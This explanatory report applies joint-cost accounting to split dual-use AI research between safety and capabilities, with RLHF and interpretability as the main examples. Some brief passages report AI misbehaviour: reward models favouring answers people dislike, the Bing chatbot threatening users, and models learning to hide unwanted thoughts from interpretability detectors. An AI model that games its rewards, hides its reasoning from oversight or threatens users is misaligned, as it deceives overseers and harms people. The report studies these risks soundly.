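# Accounting conventions for dividing dual-use AI research between safety and capabilities

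## What has to be divided, and the ways to divide it

Companies that build large AI models do both capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research tries to make models able to do more, such as write better code, solve harder problems or work longer without help. Safety research tries to keep models from causing harm, whether because users misuse them or because they behave in ways their developers never intended. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defines safety progress as "our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely". On that definition, safety is a property of how developers build capability, which partly explains why the two are hard to separate in a budget.

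People outside a company often want to know how much of its research is safety work. The usual answer is a safety share, meaning the part of a developer's research resources that it reports as safety work, together with the total used as the denominator. The choice of total matters because the same ten researchers are a large fraction of a research department but a small fraction of a whole company. The choice of resource also matters, since staff hours, money and compute (the processor time used to train and run models) can give three different shares for one laboratory in one year.

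Even with the total and the resource settled, some research belongs on both sides. Suppose a team trains a model to answer "I don't know" whenever its answer would probably be wrong. This is safety work because a doctor who consults the model is less likely to act on an invented fact, and it is capabilities work because a model with fewer errors is a better product. The team wrote one body of code and paid for one training run. In this report, "dual-use" describes AI research that serves both safety and capabilities (in arms control, it refers to civilian and military uses).

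Most of the disputed cases come from three fields. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF can make a chatbot refuse more dangerous requests, and can also make it better at following ordinary instructions.

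Interpretability is the study of the internal features and computations that produce a model's outputs. Someone who works out why a model gives a wrong answer can use the finding to detect hidden faults or to build a stronger model.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. The develop-ers' policies surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include commitments to test whether models are approaching capabilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Developers can also use the same scores to decide which skills to train next.

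A project costs the same whether the team wanted both safety and capabilities results from the start or the second result was a spillover. A spillover is an effect of safety work on capabilities (or the reverse) beyond the work's stated aim.

### Joint costs

Accountants faced this problem long before AI developers did. A joint cost yields two products at once and can't be traced to either alone. An airline that carries passengers and freight in one aircraft can charge the meals to the passengers and the pallets to the freight, but the pilots, fuel and landing fees serve both. It can split those costs by weight or by revenue. Accountants use both methods for joint costs in general, and the two give different results.

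The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas concluded that the splits in financial accounts are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that nothing observable in the outside world can verify or refute them. He made this argument in two studies published through the American Accounting Association, *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* in 1969 and a second part in 1974.

His main case was depreciation, which spreads the price of a machine over the years in which a firm uses it. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, restates the argument. The best justification for any depreciation schedule is that each year's charge follows the revenue the machine brings in that year. But a machine earns revenue together with other machines and other inputs, and unless each of them works independently of the rest, no part of the revenue can be identified as the result of that machine. The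 facts therefore fit every schedule equally well, so none can be shown to be the true one.

In Callen's example, project A costs $1,000 alone and project B costs $500 alone, but a firm that undertakes both pays only $1,484. If the accountant treats A as the original project and B as the addition, A bears $1,000 and B bears the remaining $484. If B comes first, B bears $500 and A bears $984. Halving the total would give $742 each, and Callen considers this no less reasonable a way to divide the yearly charges. The invoices and bank statements would be identical in all three cases, so they don't determine which division to use.

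The same is true of an RLHF run. If one accountant books 40% of it as safety and another books 70%, they can agree on the number of processor hours, who worked on the run, and how the model behaved before and after. They can still disagree about the split because it is not a further fact about the run.

Researchers often train a model with and without a given step to measure its effects, but the results alone cannot determine how to divide the step's cost between safety and capabilities. Such a test could show, say, that the step cut harmful answers by a third and raised a coding score by four points. To turn those effects into shares of the cost, someone has to decide how many coding points a given fall in harmful answers is worth. Where a team can vary the mix of safety and capability, it can also measure the cost of a little more safety while capability stays constant, although the extra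 costs measured this way need not add up to the total cost. Even this measurement is impossible under fixed proportions, the case that Jensen (1973) took up in *The Role of Cost in Pricing Joint Products*, because more of one product always brings more of the other.

Callen thought Thomas too gloomy, and proposed a way out through the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the results of cooperation. It takes every order in which the participants could have joined and averages what each of them adds. For two projects the amount allocated to A is

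S(A) = ½ V(A) + ½ [V(A,B) − V(B)]

where V(A) is the figure for A alone and V(A,B) the figure for both together. In the example this gives $992 for A and $492 for B. Callen's case for the formula is that no other method satisfies three axioms. A project that interacts with nothing else bears a charge that depends only on its own revenues and costs. Two projects that do not interact with each other receive the same total whether the accountant treats them together or apart. And projects with identical revenues and costs receive identical charges.

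This only partly answers Thomas. The $992 figure follows from the axioms and not from any observation, so an accountant who rejects one of the axioms has made no factual mistake. Callen more or less accepts this, saying that the method works as long as the profession agrees to the axioms, and that without some uniquely justifiable scheme "Thomas is probably correct".

A second difficulty for AI research is that the formula needs the cost of each product alone. Suppose an invented project costs 10 units, and a safety-only version would have cost 6 and a capabilities-only version 8. Safety bears 6 units if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The 6 and the 8 are hard to establish because nobody carried out the separate versions, and for a method like RLHF it is not clear that a safety-only version exists.

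Thomas himself accepted that an allocation unsuitable for general purposes can still be "highly useful for some specific purpose". He defined an allocation's range of ambiguity as how much the amount charged to one recipient can vary with the choice of method. In the invented project, the charge to safety ranges from 2 to 6 units across the two orderings alone.

In a reply to Thomas, Eckel treated incorrigibility as the general problem and arbitrariness as one form of it. Thomas had wanted accountants to stop allocating, but Eckel argued that they could instead redefine income so that a single method of calculation served the stated objective. *Matching and incorrigibility*, a later paper by Grinyer and Kouhy, describes the matter as long-standing and unresolved. Eckel's suggestion is still useful for the safety share because it means deciding what the figure is for before deciding how to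 count.

### Informing the public and meeting a requirement

A safety share can simply inform people. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses companies' publications to check a common belief about which of them do the most for safety. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls for more formal reporting, in which companies regularly disclose how much compute goes to AI research and development, to safety research and to outside customers, and third-party auditors verify the figures.

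The same figure can also determine whether a company has met a requirement. The requirement may be a minimum for safety, like OpenAI's 2023 pledge of at least 20% of the compute it had secured by then, or a maximum for capabilities. Lifland gives a 10% cap on compute for AI research and development as an example of a limit that could be enforced through audited reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) treats the two uses as separate parts of one plan. Companies first disclose their compute use and then move compute away from capabilities research, with a 15% cap as the worked example.

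A requirement gives a company a reason for relabelling, which means changing how it describes or classifies work, without changing the work, to improve a reported figure. A developer at 17% under a 15% cap on capabilities research can cut two percentage points of that research, or it can reclassify two points of dual-use research as safety and give up almost nothing. A minimum for safety research creates the same incentive. Relabelling need not involve lying, since dual-use research does serve safety and the person filling in the form may well believe the label. In the full web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) list the misclassification of capabilities compute among the problems that can arise without explicit deception.

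Companies have a reason to relabel research even when the figures only inform the public, because they care about their reputations. When the safety share is small, relabelling a little capabilities work can increase it substantially. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure has 64% of compute in capabilities research and 4% in other research. Relabelling one sixteenth of the capabilities work as other research would double the latter's share to 8%. Still, readers of a public figure can ask what went into it and discount it accordingly, whereas compliance with a cap or a minimum depends on the number itself.

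### Five counting rules

The team that trained its model to answer "I don't know" has to account for that project in the company's report. There are five main ways to do this.

Fractional attribution divides the cost of one activity between safety and capabilities in stated proportions. The most familiar version uses time shares. Team members record how long they worked towards each aim, and the cost is split in proportion to those hours. But when they spend an afternoon on a training run that serves both aims, they have to judge how to divide the time, so Thomas's problem recurs when they fill in the timesheet.

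A company that uses a mixed category reports safety, capabilities and dual-use projects on three separate lines, and leaves readers to decide how to count the dual-use work. It needs only a list of projects that shows which ones are dual-use. The safety share is then a range, from the safety line alone to the safety and dual-use lines combined. This shows the ambiguity, but makes it harder for a regulator to decide whether a company has reached 20%.

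The primary-purpose rule counts the whole activity under its main aim. If the team's project plan lists reducing invented facts as its main goal, and the company classes that goal as safety, then the entire cost counts as safety. The rule requires a stated aim, and it counts a project that is barely more about safety than capabilities the same as one that is entirely about safety.

Attribution by observed effect classifies work after it is finished, by what it turned out to improve, regardless of what the team says its aims were. The rule requires measured results for both capabilities and safety, which makes it slow, because a useful finding may take years to show up in a model. A failed project also leaves no improvement to classify it by, although it cost as much as a successful one.

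The capabilities default, proposed in 2026, counts dual-use work as capabilities unless it fits a narrow exemption. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, designed their version for limits on compute. They would rather mistakenly count harmless work as capabilities than mistakenly exempt capabilities work. The rule requires proof of narrowness, which is evidence that the work fits the exemption and does little for capabilities more generally. The "I don't know" project would seem to fail this test, since a more accurate model is a more capable one.

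Only fractional attribution estimates how much of a joint cost belongs to each side. A mixed category leaves the cost undivided, which is close to what Thomas recommended. The other three conventions assign the whole cost to one side, but the claim that all of it truly belongs there is no easier to verify than the claim that 40% does. An auditor can check the condition that triggers the label, such as whether the project plan listed safety as the aim or whether a test score changed.

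### The example ledger

The rules are easier to compare when applied to the same budget. The invented budget below covers 100 units of research resources in one year and excludes what the company spends on serving customers.

| Activity | Units | What it serves | Logged safety time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and architecture | 60 | Capabilities only | – |
| RLHF | 20 | Both | 40% |
| Evaluations | 8 | Both | 60% |
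| Interpretability | 6 | Both | 75% |
| Misuse safeguards | 6 | Safety only | – |
| Total | 100 | | |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Architecture is the design of the network. Misuse safeguards are tools such as classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Treating each of these two lines as entirely safety or entirely capabilities is a simplification that ensures any difference between the rules comes from the three lines in the middle.

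The last column gives the share of working time that staff on each dual-use line recorded as safety work; they recorded the rest as capabilities work. The ledger assumes that they filled in their timesheets in good faith. It contains no measured results, so attribution by observed effect needs a further assumption here.

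## RLHF: one method with two products

RLHF is the largest dual-use line in the example ledger, at 20 of its 100 units. It began as safety research in 2017 and reached paying customers within five years. AI researchers still disagree about whether it has done more for safety or for the race to build stronger models.

### How the method works

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments. InstructGPT, the version trained with RLHF, began to tell the story.

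The procedure has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to prompts, about 13,000 in this case, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning and involves no reinforcement learning.

In the second step the model produces between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs in which one answer beats another. The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The numbers should predict the contractors' choices through this formula:

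P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

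Third, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In simplified form, the algorithm tries to maximise

r(answer) − β × log(p_new(answer) / p_old(answer))

where p_old is the probability that the model had of giving this answer after the first step, and p_new is the probability now. The second term penalises drift away from the earlier model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty training can end up favouring answers that score well and that people would dislike.

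The accounting problem starts with the contractors' rankings, which can combine safety and capabilities in one number. If one answer is both clearer and more honest than another, the contractor ranks it higher without separating the two reasons. A developer could collect separate comparisons for honesty and usefulness and assign the contractors' wages for each set to one aim, but the training run that used both sets would still be a joint cost.

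### From safety research to product

Earlier researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the idea up to the large neural networks of the time. They wanted to address the difficulty of specifying what a person wants. To train a robot to clean a table, for example, an engineer has to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough definition will often produce behaviour that meets it but isn't what the engineer wanted. They connected this problem with worries about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems, and wrote that communicating real goals to agents would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". In the previous paragraph, they gave another reason for the work, which was that many tasks have goals that are hard to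 specify and getting past that limit "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

Both aims appear on the first page, and the experiments served both. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour for which it's unclear how to write a reward by hand. The agents needed human judgements on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, and on some tasks they did better than agents trained on the task's real score. These findings are all about what agents can learn to do. They supported the safety case because a method for conveying human goals is no use if it's too expensive to run, but they would have been just as useful to a capabilities team.

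Paul Christiano says he and others at OpenAI spent the next few years moving the method to language models, after which some of the team began to apply it to products. InstructGPT came out of that effort. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers, and trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In their best-known result, people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

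Whether better instruction-following is a safety result depends on the definition. Ouyang and colleagues called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, so the improvement counted as alignment. A customer choosing a model to pay for would have read the same results as a measure of quality.

The results closer to ordinary ideas of safety were uneven. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but was no less toxic without that instruction and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxic text. It did no better on two tests of social bias. The most consistent improvement was in following instructions, and whether that makes a model safer depends a good deal on who gives them.

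RLHF also had an "alignment tax", the team's term for capability lost through alignment training. The first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the RLHF stage, although the model still lagged on some tests. A large, permanent loss would have made RLHF easier to classify as safety work, because a company seldom makes its product worse unless it has another goal.

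The RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The supervised version took 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues described this compute as the cost of increasing alignment, and concluded that more investment of this kind was "more cost-effective than training larger models", at least for their customers' tasks. An accountant who followed their label would count all 60 petaflop/s-days as safety, while one who considered what the compute replaced, a larger model, would count them as capabilities. In 2022 the choice hardly affected a company's total, since it moved less than 2% of the training compute.

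### Reinforcement learning as a route to capability

It matters more now because reinforcement learning no longer relies only on human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods that developers use after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR doesn't require people to say which answer they prefer, because a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code.

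According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from scaling up pretraining a millionfold, and leading developers then shifted to large amounts of reinforcement learning of pretrained models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) credits reinforcement learning with many of the most important abilities of current models, including reasoning at length before answering and working as agents. It reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models and $0.9 million for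 the smaller.

Some of the evidence that the money buys capability comes from comparing models with similar pretraining. Loss, a standard measure of pretraining, is roughly how badly a model predicts text, and it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of figures from Anthropic, lists GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 at almost the same loss, about 0.904, but at 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the difference, though the comparison doesn't isolate it from other changes between the models.

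The timing fits too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that the frontier of a similar index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the same cause, arriving later. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, also thinks that long chains of reasoning, mostly trained with RLVR, probably sped up general progress.

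Controlled evidence comes from much smaller models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, varying how much compute each stage received. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already favoured, but on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent. When the model had sixteen attempts at each puzzle, the gains from reinforcement learning were small, and extra pretraining was often a better use of compute. Small chess models are a weak guide to what a leading developer should do, but the rising share for reinforcement learning matches what developers have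 done.

Suppose a company decided early on to count reinforcement learning on language models as safety. That was defensible while the method was used mainly to train on human feedback. Under the same rule today, the company would report its reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics as safety work, and the reported safety share would rise whenever it scaled up this training to make its models more capable.

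A narrower rule that covers only human feedback avoids the worst of this problem, but the training stages are no longer very separate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. The *MiMo-V2.6* developers mix many kinds of task in each training batch of a single run, with 1,568 prompts and 16 attempts at each. A company can still trace part of the cost of such a run by counting the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) used for prompts about dangerous requests and for coding prompts, then charging the first to safety and the second to capabilities. That seems better than sorting by the name of the algorithm. It doesn't help when an answer to a single prompt is rewarded for being both honest and useful,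 which is the original problem with RLHF.

### The dispute over RLHF's net effect

In 2023 Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended his decision to work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected this to run into problems, because some consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well only until it had an opportunity to misbehave. But he thought researchers would learn more about those failures from a working system than from speculation, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same components. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to had thought training on human judgements was impractical for much more mundane reasons.

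He also responded to the charge that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered to their revenue. He thought holding back would only have hidden what models could do and made later progress more abrupt. In what he called a wild guess, he estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

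Critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022. One argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the chatbot had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. On this view, its release was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* criticizes the method with a different emphasis. It describes a "capabilities capture", in which a method meant as a stepping stone to more robust alignment techniques became more prominent for its effect on capabilities than on safety.

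Christiano replied that the ChatGPT argument overstated RLHF's effect. OpenAI had already sold access to two similar models, one with supervised tuning and one with RLHF, and in the comparisons he had seen, the difference was real but modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its training as a conversational assistant, its ease of access and the public's ignorance of how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect.

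The two sides were closer on the size of the effect than their language suggested. The critic assumed total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic, who thought this money was more likely than most to go directly into building general AI, estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both figures are guesses about the effect of ChatGPT's release. RLHF accounts for only part of that effect, and the two never agreed on how much.

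They disagreed about whether a cheaper substitute existed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to insult and threaten its users in early 2023, the critic treated it as a natural experiment, because Microsoft seemed to have trained the chatbot without RLHF and the result was hard to sell. Others answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since older models without RLHF did not share some of its faults, such as constant repetition. The episode is weak evidence because nobody outside Microsoft knew for certain how it had trained the model.

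The Bing argument raises a problem for any cost split, though. If the critic was right, RLHF was commercially valuable *because* it stopped a chatbot from behaving badly. The safety effect and the commercial effect would then be the same change in behaviour, which two groups valued for different reasons.

Some people who classify the 2017 work as safety research do not classify all later RLHF research that way. Christiano wrote that RLHF research is not automatically good for alignment and should come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. At least one participant in these debates who valued the first few papers said that a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would be basically a capabilities paper.

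### Dividing a joint cost of 20

The ledger's 20 units of RLHF can illustrate how the dispute affects a cost split. Doubling the figures for the earlier 10-unit project gives a joint cost (J) of 20 units, compared with 12 for a programme aimed only at safety (S) and 16 for one aimed only at capabilities (C). Two separate programmes would cost 28, so the joint programme saves 8, and each method below is a way to divide that saving between safety and capabilities.

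| Method | Charge to safety | Safety bears | Capabilities bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | J − C | 4 | 16 |
| Stand-alone | S | 12 | 8 |
| Shapley | ½S + ½(J − C) | 8 | 12 |
| Proportional | J × S / (S + C) | 8.6 | 11.4 |

The incremental method charges safety only for what it adds to an existing capabilities programme, so safety keeps the whole saving. It suits a company that would have trained the model anyway for commercial reasons. Christiano's claim that companies would have developed RLHF regardless favours this method. But the more persuasive the claim is as a defence against the accusation of speeding up AI, the less of the cost a company can claim as its contribution to safety.

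The stand-alone method charges safety the full cost of a separate programme and credits the saving to capabilities. It would suit a laboratory that had set out to do safety research and then found a commercial use for the results. A company can't apply either method to both aims at once. Charging both their incremental costs, 4 and 8, would leave 8 units uncovered, and charging both their stand-alone costs would exceed the total by 8.

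With two aims, the Shapley value splits the saving equally, 4 units each. The proportional method charges each aim the same percentage of its stand-alone cost, about 71%, so capabilities, the more expensive programme, gets more of the saving. In this example, the two methods differ by only about 0.6 units.

Any charge to safety between 4 and 12 assigns each aim no more than it would have needed alone, so none is obviously unfair to either. If the ledger's other dual-use lines stay at their logged safety time, the company's safety share is 19.3% under the incremental method and 27.3% under the stand-alone method. The company would therefore meet a 20% minimum only under the stand-alone method.

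The 12 and the 16 are guesses, as the separate costs were in the smaller example, and InstructGPT shows how hard it would be to get better estimates. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors prioritize helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A safety-only version would have needed different instructions and probably different prompts. It would also have needed some standard of usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is harmless and very cheap to make, but its cost would not be a reasonable estimate for the safety half of InstructGPT.

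The capabilities-only figure depends on who is right in the dispute over substitutes. If Christiano was right that training on good dialogues gives nearly the same product, capabilities alone might have cost 10 units instead of 16, which would raise safety's incremental charge to 10 and its Shapley value to 11. If the critic was right that only full RLHF would have produced a product people wanted, capabilities alone would have cost the whole 20, and safety's incremental charge would fall to zero and its Shapley value to 6. The InstructGPT compute figures aren't enough to resolve the dispute. The supervised model needed about a twelfth of the compute of the RLHF model, but people liked its answers less, and someone would have to judge how much of the product was missing.

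The figures also depend on whether the programme's cost includes pretraining. Both separate programmes would need a pretrained model, but the 60 units of pretraining are recorded on another line of the ledger. If the accountant adds them to all three figures, the costs become 72, 76 and 80. The incremental charge to safety is still 4, but its Shapley value rises from 8 to 38 because safety now bears half of the pretraining cost.

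A company could therefore raise its safety share by revising its estimates, without changing its research or its invoices. If it estimated that each separate programme would cost 14 units, the Shapley charge to safety would rise from 8 to 10. An auditor could ask for the reasoning behind the new estimates, but could not check them against anything the company had done. If the auditor requires only that neither programme alone would cost more than the joint one, and that the two separate programmes together would cost at least as much as the joint one, the Shapley charge to safety can be anything from 0 to 20.

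## Interpretability and evaluations: stated purpose against measured effect

RLHF produces both safety and capability gains in one training run. Interpretability research produces knowledge, which somebody else may later use to build a stronger model. An evaluation changes a model only when a developer acts on the score. The effects of interpretability and evaluation spending (6 and 8 units in the example ledger) can therefore appear years later and in a different organisation.

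### From a safety finding to new architectures

The best-documented spillover from interpretability begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2022), which studied transformers, the network design behind most large language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head uses what followed the earlier A to make B more likely. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation.

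Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads formed in the same short period in which in-context learning sharply improved. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. Their stated purpose was safety, as they hoped that reverse-engineering models would let researchers address safety problems more systematically. They also noted that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long input.

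Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used the finding to investigate why state space models were worse at language than models that use attention. State space models carry a running summary of the text, whereas attention compares every token with every other. Their computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, while that of attention grows with the square of the length. The paper used two small tasks that, on Olsson and colleagues' account, underlie most in-context learning. In one, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it has to remember several pairs and supply the second half of one of them.

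On the first task, a model with attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. Guessing would score 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens across the text. They built a new layer, H3, with a part for each ability, and it solved both tasks almost perfectly. They also measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, on ordinary web text. H3 reached 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 or more for the older state space models. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

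Other architecture researchers also drew on interpretability work. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post on this episode, notes that the designers of Hyena, a successor to H3, thanked "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". *Mamba* (2023) credits the induction-heads task to Olsson and colleagues and calls it "surprisingly predictive" of in-context learning in large models. Mamba's designers trained it on sequences of 256 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to about a million. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) still uses induction-head tasks, and proves for a simple setting that a gate controlled by the model's stored state can solve some that a gate controlled only by the current input cannot.

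It is hard to say how much of this should count against the original research. The case study concluded that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, because their type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the leading one, but that the episode made the risks of publishing interpretability research more serious. At least one participant in the debate framed the question as a Shapley value and guessed that interpretability's part was small, since testing architectures on toy tasks was not a new idea. Fu and colleagues' account gives this guess some support, since they credit associative recall to another source and modelled their layer loosely on an earlier design called linear attention. A proper Shapley calculation would require an estimate of how soon someone would have built H3 without the induction-heads work, which nobody knows.

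### Interpretability inside the training loop

In 2022 the capability use was a by-product, but some recent interpretability research is intended to improve training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, recommends using models' internal representations to design reinforcement learning algorithms and lists early successes.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied the idea to hallucinations, claims that a model invents. A stronger model with web search first labeled claims in a smaller model's answers as supported or invented. The team then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict those labels. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model had to maintain, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and probes scored its attempts.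 Using the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as asking the stronger model each time.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Of the 58 points, only 10 came from the model itself becoming less prone to invent things. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 from the corrections resolving the errors they addressed. This work is related to the "I don't know" project and has the same ambiguity. Prasad and colleagues describe using internal features as "oversight signals to intentionally design models with desirable capabilities".

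Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use interpretability before training begins. They compare the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset to find which concepts separate them, and so what a model is likely to learn. Training on one popular open dataset, they found, left a model easier to jailbreak, which means easier to talk out of its safeguards. One of their remedies changes the reward:

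r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Reversing the sign of the correction trains the model to express more of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues used their methods to strengthen safeguards and to make a model more playful or more formal. A company could charge each training run to its aim, but the cost of developing the method would still be joint.

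In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire expects its approach to bring both more efficient learning from feedback and better alignment, and attributes both to the same technique. It also says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence. Anyone applying a primary-purpose rule would have to choose one of the project's two stated aims.

A project's effect on safety could also turn from positive to negative. Many researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a short forum question, repeats a common warning: if developers penalise the bad thoughts a detector picks up, the model may learn to have them in a form the detector misses. Goodfire acknowledges this tension and suggests using different techniques for training and testing. It also reports that, after it ran the scoring on a frozen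 copy of the model, its hallucination probe still worked on the trained model. This is encouraging but covers only one behaviour. If the warning proves right for other behaviours, a project could reduce hallucinations but soon ruin a useful safety check.

### Counting when done or when used

Suppose the ledger's 6 units of interpretability went to the induction-heads research. If the other dual-use lines stay at their logged safety time, the company's safety share is 24.8% with all 6 units counted as safety and 18.8% with all 6 counted as capabilities. At the end of the first year, the company reports 24.8% and meets a 20% minimum, because no capability effect is observable until researchers at two universities later build H3.

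If the company never revises its figure, attribution by observed effect hardly differs from attribution by purpose, at least for basic research. If it restates the figure, the company can fall below the minimum because of what outsiders did with a published paper. That would give companies a reason to publish less, since a finding nobody else sees can't have a measured effect elsewhere. Charging the spillover to the year it happens doesn't work well either, because the company spent nothing on it that year.

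It is more practical to classify the research when the company pays for it and to classify any later training run that uses it as a separate activity. The H3 work would then appear in the accounts of the people who did it. This method does not measure the full effect of the original research, but I think that is unavoidable in an annual figure.

### Sorting research by its character

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks alignment and capabilities are properties of AI systems, and that people run into trouble when they apply the words to research, because major discoveries tend to be useful in many ways and researchers disagree about which effects are good. He also thinks most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, because it improves performance in a narrow domain and won't generalise far.

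Ngo would instead judge the work by its character, along two dimensions. One runs from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour, which may be rare and may occur mainly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. The other runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of a model's internal cognition. Scaling up models is average-case engineering, so it is in the capabilities corner. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, is in the opposite corner. Ngo puts mechanistic interpretability next to that corner, and RLHF in the engineering row, halfway towards the worst case.

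An accountant could apply this test to the research plan on the day a project starts. The induction-heads work would count as close to alignment, regardless of what Fu and colleagues did later.

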